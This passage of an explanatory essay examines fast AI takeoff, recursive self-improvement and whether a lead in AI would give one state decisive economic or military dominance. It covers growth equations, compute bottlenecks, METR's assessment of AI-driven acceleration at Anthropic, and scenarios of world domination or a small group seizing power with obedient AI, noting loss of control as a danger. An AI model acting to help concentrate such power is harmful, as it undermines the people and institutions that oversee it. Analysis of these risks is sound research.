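# Fast AI takeoff, great-power competition and state intervention

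## What is a fast AI takeoff, and why is it thought to decide who leads the world?

A fast AI takeoff is a hypothetical period of months or a few years in which artificial intelligence would go from roughly human ability to abilities far beyond those of any person. Most people who expect one think AI systems would cause it by taking over the research that produces better AI systems. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it was discussed mainly by mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists. Since 2024, it has also been used to argue that governments should own, direct or fund AI development, on the grounds that the first state to go through a fast takeoff would come to dominate every other.

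Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Its starting point is not clearly defined, and Rendall and colleagues note that a few writers think AGI has already arrived.

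One possible cause of a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration in AI progress that begins when AI systems improve their successors, which then improve theirs. This work is done mainly at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It uses compute, the computing power needed to train, test and run AI systems.

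### From Good to Aschenbrenner

The classic statement of the idea is the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people could. Repeating this step would produce an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014).

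Researchers now call Good's loop recursive self-improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses the term broadly to cover runaway growth, a modest boost to the speed of research, and gains that soon taper off. So one can accept that AI is already helping to build AI and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow.

Bostrom, also a philosopher at Oxford when the book came out, turned Good's speculation into a question about power. On Bostrom's account, the speed of improvement is the effort going into it divided by the difficulty of further gains, and at some "crossover" point the AI begins to supply most of the effort. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives Bostrom's three speeds as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. Usage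 has since changed, and almost everyone would now call a one-year takeoff fast, though it is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

Bostrom then asked what would happen if one project went through the takeoff ahead of the rest, and coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for superiority "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This is a high standard, because a project could be far ahead of its rivals and still be unable to dictate terms to the world. Mateusz, who analysed the race argument in 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to get the political outcomes it fought for.

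Leopold Aschenbrenner made the case for state action in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, he launched the 165-page essay series together with an investment fund for AGI, which gave him a financial stake in the forecast.

The chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* opens with Good's passage but ends the quotation just before the condition about control, which Aschenbrenner does treat as a serious problem elsewhere. The chapter argues that once AI can do the job of an AI researcher, a lab could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and get from AGI to superintelligence possibly within a year. Aschenbrenner expected a state with superintelligence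 to hold a "decisive economic and military advantage", and thought a lead of only months could determine who gained it if the intelligence explosion was rapid. He thought China could still compete by building more power plants and data centres and by stealing the algorithms. For these reasons, *The Project*, a later chapter, forecasts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

Mateusz attributes the race argument's current prominence largely to this essay and to *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the same year. Before 2024, "AI race" could just as easily mean commercial rivalry. By the end of that year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was recommending a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI first.

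### What a lead is worth

A six-month lead matters little in most technologies, but simple arithmetic shows why it might be decisive in a fast AI takeoff.

Suppose that capability doubles every *d* months for the leader and the follower alike, and that the follower is *L* months behind. After *t* months the leader has reached $C \times 2^{t/d}$, where *C* is the leader's starting level. The follower is where the leader was *L* months earlier, at $C \times 2^{(t-L)/d}$. Divide one by the other and both *C* and *t* drop out:

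$$\text{ratio} = 2^{L/d}$$

| Capability doubles every | 2-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 4 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

If AI capability doubles every six months, a developer with a six-month lead is twice as capable as its rival; if it doubles every month, the same lead makes the developer 64 times as capable. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would, by this mechanism, widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

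Aschenbrenner's figures fit the formula. He estimates that algorithms have recently improved by half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, which means a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, a six-month lead is a 1.8-fold advantage. In the explosion he forecasts, algorithms would improve by five orders of magnitude in one year, a doubling about every three weeks, and the same lead would be about a 300-fold advantage.

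The 300-fold figure in that example refers to efficiency, meaning how much AI work a lab gets out of a given amount of compute. Ord observes that recent mathematical models measure efficiency because intelligence is so hard to measure, and that they really describe a "labour explosion", a rapid growth in the number of AI workers one can run. A lab that is 64 times more efficient can run 64 times as many AI workers on the same chips. That doesn't mean its AI is 64 times as clever, let alone that its country has 64 times the output or firepower.

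The ratios illustrate why speed matters, but they do not measure power. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked whether a computer that works out twice as many square roots in the same time is twice as smart, or smarter by a fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead. If each doubling of raw power adds the same few days, a ratio of 64, which is six doublings, amounts to six modest steps. The formula also assumes that both sides keep doubling at the same rate, with no theft and no ceiling. If progress levels off, the follower reaches the same level later.

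A lead can also give a developer time for safety work. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, imagined a developer who needs six more months to build and test a means of control after the AI itself is ready. If a rival is close behind, taking those months means giving up the lead. Aschenbrenner agrees, and wants a long American lead partly so that the country can "cash in" some of it for safety work. As the table shows, at one doubling a month, a leader six months ahead has 64 times its rival's capability, but would lose that whole advantage by pausing for six months to work on safety.

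### A decisive lead without a fast takeoff

Fast takeoff and decisive advantage are separate claims, though writers often treat them as one. A 2020 summary of *Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's view that the leading project might gain a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast".

Daniel Kokotajlo, later a researcher at OpenAI, made the fullest early case for this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). Kokotajlo accepted the sceptics' scenario for the sake of argument. In it, AI progress resembles the Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster, with many competitors trading and stealing ideas and no single project making a sudden leap. Kokotajlo estimated that a lead of about thirty years would have let one power beat all the others during the real Industrial Revolution. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by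 1860, and Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939, moved back to 1910, would have had about a 90% chance against the whole world. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead would be between four months and three years. Leads of about a year are normal in technology, so Kokotajlo put the chance at 30% or more that even this gradual future would include a single project able to take over the world.

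"Gradual" here means without a jump. A gradual transition could still be over within a decade, so it differs from a fast takeoff partly in whether progress jumps, not only in how long it takes.

Kokotajlo later conceded that one step in the argument was wrong. If a leader relies mostly on public research, its lead in months shrinks as the general pace rises, unless its stock of secret ideas grows just as fast. For example, if a leader holds 120 secret ideas and its rival discovers ten a month, the lead is a year. If published research then speeds everyone up tenfold, the rival discovers a hundred ideas a month, and the same 120 secrets give a lead of about five weeks. A short lead may still be enough when everything is moving quickly, but someone would need to show that the lead would last.

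Others expect gradual progress to spread power out. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a slow takeoff is more likely to leave many powers in place, because commercial developers would license copies of their AI and competitors would have time to catch up. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued similarly in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He thought very fast change could well give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional if change were slower.

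By one estimate in that discussion, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, and Christiano thought even that would leave it with only a modest share of world output. A 10,000-fold increase is a little over 13 doublings, which would take just over a year at one month each, or more than six years at six months each. Six years would give others plenty of time to copy the technology, regulate it or confiscate it. A great power starts from a far larger base. A country with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share, would only need to triple its output to match everyone else combined. So the threshold is much lower for a state than for a company, and a state might cross it without any explosion.

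A fast takeoff also does not guarantee dominance, since two rivals could enter one within days of each other. Aschenbrenner worries about a version of this, in which China steals a finished automated researcher and starts its own intelligence explosion.

### The argument as a chain

Set out in full, the case for state action has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Once AI systems do AI research, progress becomes very fast.
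2. A lead in AI turns into economic or military power.
3. The lead lasts long enough for the leader to use it.
4. The leader controls the AI it has built.
5. Rivals cannot stop the leader, whether by sabotage, by war or by other means.
6. Therefore the state must own, direct or fund AI development.

All five premises have to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole set about a 33% chance. Kokotajlo's argument does not require very fast progress, but it depends even more on the lead lasting.

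Some of the premises are also in tension. Faster progress makes a given lead worth more but leaves less time to find out whether the AI does what its makers want. The more decisive the advantage looks, the more reason a rival has to act before the leader can gain it. Rendall and colleagues count war and loss of control among the main dangers of a race for this advantage.

Even if all five assumptions hold, it does not follow that the state should own, direct or fund anything. A subsidy would achieve nothing if private companies would have taken the same country to superintelligence first with their own money. State ownership may be unnecessary if security rules and outside inspection would protect the lead, and a government takeover might slow the work down. Mateusz identifies two further assumptions that advocates rarely defend: that it would be good for the United States to hold such power,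 and that racing remains its best option even after China responds, perhaps with a crash programme that China would not otherwise have started.

The same beliefs can even support the opposite policy. In July 2026 Kokotajlo and five co-authors, who take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, proposed delaying it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they would slow the research, require the labs to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries.

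## How fast could AI improve once it does its own research?

How fast AI would improve by doing its own research depends on two opposing effects. Better AI can do more research, but each further improvement is harder to find than the last.

### The loop and its equation

In the feedback loop, a lab's AI systems propose changes to the way it trains models, write the code and run the experiments. Some of the changes work, and the next model is more capable or needs less computing power to run. The lab then uses this model for research in place of the old one. It now gets more research done with the same chips, so the next improvements come sooner.

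Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, focus on improvements in software, meaning algorithms, code and training data. A lab can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture. The group, which includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, estimated how large an AI workforce could be. They divided the amount of text OpenAI's models can generate in a day by the amount a model generates in doing one day of a researcher's work. If expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models, the result is about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the few thousand that frontier labs employ.

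Most attempts to work out what such a workforce would achieve start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies:

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

*A* is the level of technology, which for AI usually means how much a lab gets out of each unit of compute, and $\dot{A}$ is the speed at which it rises. *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. *λ* accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If *λ* is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice the progress. *β* accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If *β* is 1, the percentage growth that the same staff produce halves each time the technology doubles. With human researchers, steady growth therefore requires an ever larger staff.

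AI labour changes this, because the technology now supplies the staff. If a lab devotes an amount of compute *C* to running AI researchers, their number is *C* times *A*. Ord puts *CA* in place of *L*:

$$\dot{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta} \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Suppose *A* doubles while the chips stay the same. The AI workforce also doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$, but new ideas become harder to find, which divides it by $2^{\beta}$. The growth rate therefore rises with each doubling if *λ* is larger than *β*, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if *λ* is smaller.

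Writers summarize this with one number, *r*, for the returns to research effort, but they do not all define it the same way. Chan and colleagues use the ratio *λ/β*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Ord's *r* is the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*. Both cross 1 when *λ* equals *β*, but they can differ widely elsewhere. With *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.3, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.3. Almost all published estimates are ratios.

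### What the estimates imply

Chan and colleagues take their figures from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Ho and Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill compared the growth of research effort in three fields of AI, measured by the number of published papers, with the growth of software efficiency in the same fields. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists several of the published values, including Erdil and colleagues' older estimate for chess programs.

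| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Chan and colleagues turned these estimates into a timetable that starts when AI has taken over all of the research. Averaged over the three fields, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. The first doubling would take about 4.5 months at today's pace, and the first nine, each shorter than the last, would take 17 months in total. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

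As AI progress accelerates, a six-month lead over a rival becomes a larger advantage. At the starting pace, the advantage is a factor of about 2.5. If the rival followed the same path six months behind, the leader's advantage at the 17-month mark would be around fortyfold.

The calculation is less robust than the estimates of *r* it uses, because it depends on the difference between *λ* and *β* as well as on their ratio. Halving both leaves *r* unchanged but makes the tenfold speed-up take about twice as long. There is reason to suspect that both are too high, because a *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas duplicated effort would make progress less than double. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic but hope that errors in the two exponents largely cancel in the ratio. These errors would not cancel in the difference.

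Counting papers is also a crude way to measure effort. Researchers took important ideas for language models from computer vision, and a count of language papers leaves out that work. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's own growth. From late 2022, the company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model software roughly tripled each year. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, these figures imply an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold, where progress fades. This method also leaves out relevant work, in this case the academic research that OpenAI drew on. Academic effort probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate.

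### Compute for experiments

An AI researcher needs compute to test a promising idea. If the number of chips stays fixed while the AI workforce multiplies, the workers may spend their time waiting for compute. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, to measure how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If *σ* is above 1, extra thought can replace extra experiments, for instance by choosing better what to test. If *σ* is below 1, research needs both, and the scarcer one limits progress.

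Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the condition for an explosion in each case. If *σ* is above 1, the familiar condition applies and *λ* must be greater than *β*. If *σ* is below 1, ideas must become easier to find as technology advances. That is hard to believe, since human researchers alone would then be enough to set off an explosion.

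Whitfill and Wu then estimated *σ* from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. When they treated compute as a plain quantity, they got 2.58, which makes staff and compute easy substitutes. But the largest models grew so quickly that experiments near their scale became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

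These contradictory answers are based on 27 data points. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, which effectively means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The disagreement is over whether small experiments reliably predict what will work in the largest models, and the labs are best placed to know.

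Software progress could also speed up greatly despite a compute bottleneck. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an analysis by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a standard formula to estimate the limit. With *σ* at about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress about 30 times, so a year of progress would take about 12 days. But the limit is very sensitive to *σ*. If compute and labour carry equal weight and *σ* is 0.5, the same formula allows progress to go only twice as fast.

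Ho and Whitfill considered the case between these regimes, where *σ* is exactly 1 and only labour's share of the research effort counts towards the loop. They put that share at about a third, which cuts every central estimate of *r* by about two-thirds. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and none of the others stays above 1. Compute for experiments is the strongest candidate among the frictions for stopping an explosion.

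### Data, stubborn tasks and training runs

Models have learned mainly from internet text, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply of it to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even today's rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, labs have got around this by training models on their own attempts, which a computer can check. The same approach suits AI research, because an AI agent can change a training method and measure the result. Biology is harder because the feedback comes from slow and noisy laboratory work. An intelligence explosion that relied on checkable tasks might therefore produce systems far better at software than at most other things people do, and a state would gain less from such systems than from superintelligence.

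Some research tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time. If a tenth of the work still takes people as long as it does now, making the rest instantaneous speeds up the whole only tenfold. Davidson and colleagues found in 2026 that an explosion could still occur if automation spread across tasks fast enough, though their model allowed for progress in hardware as well as software. Nobody outside the labs has good data on which tasks are hard to automate.

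The last friction is the time it takes to train a frontier model, which can be three months or more. Having a thousand times as many researchers does not make the run finish sooner. Labs can improve an existing model between runs and find ways to reach the same ability with less training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either helps.

### The time around the loop

Ord shows that this waiting time changes the mathematics. The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, and when *r* is above 1 it has a vertical asymptote, a date by which technology passes every finite level. In the timetable above, the growth rate reaches ten times today's after about 17 months, and *A* becomes infinite after about 19. Researchers who use such models expect them to break down before that date.

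Real improvement comes in steps. Ord calls the time one cycle of improvement takes the generation time, and proves that growth reaches a vertical asymptote only if the gains add up without limit and the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. A 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. In it, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, then work twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so that all the doublings are over within four years.

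If the generation time has a minimum, however short, growth cannot reach an asymptote, because only finitely many turns of the loop fit between any two dates and each adds a finite amount. Even without a minimum, the generation time may not shrink fast enough to produce an asymptote. For example, if successive turns take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total time grows without limit. Growth can still be faster than exponential in these cases, and Ord thinks this is the more likely outcome.

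Ord thinks it plausible that progress starts at the pace of human research, then accelerates as AI takes over more of the work and shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, growth settles into a steady but much faster exponential and eventually levels off at a ceiling. That ceiling might come from physics, the design of present-day neural networks or a shortage of training data, so it could lie far below the best possible intelligence.

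On the 17-month timetable, efficiency would double about every two weeks once progress reached ten times today's pace. If a new model still took three months to train, each would have to be about a hundred times as efficient as the last to keep up. Unless labs could make most of their gains between training runs, progress would have fallen behind the timetable by then.

The process could still be fast and dangerous. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

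### More AI workers or better ones

Jones's equation treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli, an economist at the research centre GovAI, points out that it therefore implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli replaces the single quantity *A* with two, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of work that a unit of compute yields on those tasks.

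An explosion then requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the lab has vast numbers of AI workers waiting for people to do the tasks that AI can't. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI workers has to cover more and more tasks.

In Tadepalli's baseline, efficiency grew by 0.92 log units a year and research effort by 0.86. The ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, Tadepalli used the time horizon from the non-profit METR, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli compared the growth of the horizon with the spread of task lengths in METR's test set, and estimated that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. That puts the returns on capability at 3.45, with a range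 from 0.60 to 8.22.

Of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from these uncertain ranges, 49% produced an explosion. Tadepalli does not offer this figure as a probability, and it probably overstates the case for an explosion, since the model leaves out compute for experiments. The finding that efficiency is the weaker side is more robust, and it held in 80% of the simulations. It also implies that news about ever longer tasks, which gets most of the public attention, is of little use in predicting an explosion. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while learning how fast the time horizon grows would remove almost none.

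### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad made a broader case for doubt in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), which disputes the view that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad argues that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence, and that the philosophers who defend it, chiefly David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, have not supplied it. Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt the claim. First, ideas get harder to find. Keeping up the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, for example, took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Second, a process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part. Third, all growth eventually runs into physical limits. Fourth, decades of exponential growth in computing power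 have produced only roughly linear gains in chess, Go and weather forecasting.

The point about ideas is correct, but *β* already allows for it. A field can need ever more researchers and still have returns far above 1, as the chip example shows. Research effort grew 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times, which makes *r* about 5. Chan and colleagues caution that such figures count spending on equipment as well as labour and so overstate what researchers alone would achieve.

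Ord's discussion of measurement weakens the argument from chess. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady yearly rise in points is the same as exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. This ambiguity is also a problem for advocates of an intelligence explosion, who have no agreed scale on which intelligence explodes. Ho and Whitfill make the related concession that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change little in the world.

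Physical limits matter to a race between states only if they stop growth early. Growth that ended after a thousandfold gain would fall short of a singularity, but it could still give a decisive lead to the state that got there first. Of Thorstad's objections, the one about bottlenecks holds up best. Evidence on compute has not answered it, and the models in which an explosion is likely mostly get that result by leaving bottlenecks out.

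### What the companies have measured

Until 2026, the debate had to rely on history and theory. The labs now use AI for enough of their research that its effects show up in their records, although each lab records something different.

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though this estimate was also very uncertain, and was confident that faster growth in training compute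 was not the cause.

The main evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Such an index favours tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the gain, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the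 year.

Staff estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's speed is not the same as the company's. Anthropic's contributors were also merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some colleagues disagree, and the calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

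A doubling of the pace is far short of the tenfold acceleration in the models, and it does not show whether *r* is above 1. Handing work to AI can cause a one-time speedup even if *r* is below 1 and the gains later fade. Anthropic's compute was also growing throughout, whereas the models hold it fixed. Ord warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding.

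Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In a comment quoted by thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, based on the report and the policy, she thought the company had probably already crossed it. She was interpreting METR's evidence and added no new measurement. In a statement of 5 November 2026, reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish promised a company analysis within weeks, including where Anthropic stood against the policy.

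METR's time horizon covers models from several companies. According to Chan and colleagues, it doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend held, AI systems could complete projects of several months by mid-2028. Three months is shorter than the 4.3-month doubling time Tadepalli used, so it strengthens the side of that model that was already strong. But long horizons are difficult to measure. As of August 2026, when Ord wrote, METR's tasks took humans at most 16 hours, and METR warned against using them to estimate longer horizons. METR's other November report is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

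A long time horizon does not necessarily mean proportionally faster research. METR (2026) explained in January that estimating the speed-up also requires knowing how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the results. The tasks used to measure time horizons are also tidier than most work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

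Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages far shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. It also fell behind the forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which superintelligence arrives in 2027. Some gap is to be expected, because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark. Naam's stronger point is that the gap is widening, which is a reason to distrust forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

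The labs also track how much they use AI. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did by itself, with only broad human oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Google reports using AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas. These figures measure how widely a lab uses AI, but not how much faster it progresses. In Jones's terms, a lab whose AI only offset the growing difficulty of research would progress no faster than before.

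## Would a lead in AI become economic dominance?

A country's lead in AI adds to its economic power only if its companies and public services use better models to produce more. Even then, the lead may not grow into dominance. If two economies both grow by 2% a year, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. For one country to outgrow all the others, being ahead would have to make its economy grow faster.

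### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that AGI could produce this kind of growth. Today a country can turn extra output into extra workers only slowly, because people take decades to raise and train. If AI and robots could do every kind of work, a country could invest its output in more of them, and they would produce more output to invest. Davidson expects growth would then keep accelerating, but concedes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

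Davidson illustrates the argument with a formula for output *Y* after *t* years:

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

*Y₀* is output at the start and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times *Y*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one country starts with twice the output of another, and they initially grow at 4% and 2% a year. The larger economy is six times the size of the smaller after 20 years and 26 times after 24. The formula breaks down by year 25, when it gives infinite output for the larger economy.

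Trade makes it harder for a single country to turn a lead in AI into economic dominance. Countries that trade freely supply one another with the inputs to growth, so they grow as one economy. If all the other countries traded freely with one another, they would have about three-quarters of world output and would outgrow the United States. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

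Davidson thinks the United States could become economically dominant through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The US share is 25%, which is too large to rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would bring it to about 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

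No country makes everything it needs, least of all advanced chips, which depend on suppliers such as the Dutch machine maker ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would soon make up the loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or get better terms by threatening to withdraw.

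Davidson finds diffusion a more convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader has to invent. Foreign developers can train their models on the output of any AI that the leader sells access to, and foreign engineers can take apart the chips and robots it exports. AI is also most valuable when combined with factories, machines and workers, most of which are outside the United States. For example, American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, who would then build the new robots in Germany and use them to build more.

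How much copying helps the followers depends on their own AI. If the leader's AI redesigns a product every few weeks, human engineers who need a year to copy it will produce something obsolete. Followers whose own AI is only slightly worse could copy almost as fast as the leader invents.

To prevent diffusion, the American government would have to stop its companies from making some of their most profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. In the most likely version, an American-led bloc extends today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian states. In another, a small group seizes power and runs the economy with obedient AI. Members of a bloc would also have reason to hesitate, because a majority of them could later outgrow the rest in the same way. Davidson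 thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments might reassure them.

Even a successful leader would eventually reach the limits of technology, and other countries could then catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of these resources.

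How fast factories can reproduce themselves also matters. Davidson considers a single AI company that owns $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. The company would have to double its capital every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. Davidson estimates about one doubling a year just after AGI, so the company would need almost nine years. In a later note, Davidson found faster doubling more plausible if an intelligence explosion in software came first.

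### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

Sytsma (2026) studied the same problem in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation. A decisive economic advantage is an economic lead that reinforces itself until a rival can no longer catch up. A country with such a lead cannot necessarily coerce others, and Sytsma leaves open whether the lead would bring military or political dominance.

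The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and four gaps between them:

- the technology gap, Δ*x*, is the difference in how productive a unit of labour is, whether human or AI
- the deployment gap, Δ*z*, is the difference in how much AI labour the economy uses
- the hardware gap, Δ*h*, is the difference in chips, data centres and energy for running AI
- the capital gap, Δ*κ*, is the difference in other machines, buildings and equipment per person.

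All the gaps are logarithms. A gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and a gap of 4.6 means a hundred times as much. They combine into the gap in income per person, Δ*y*:

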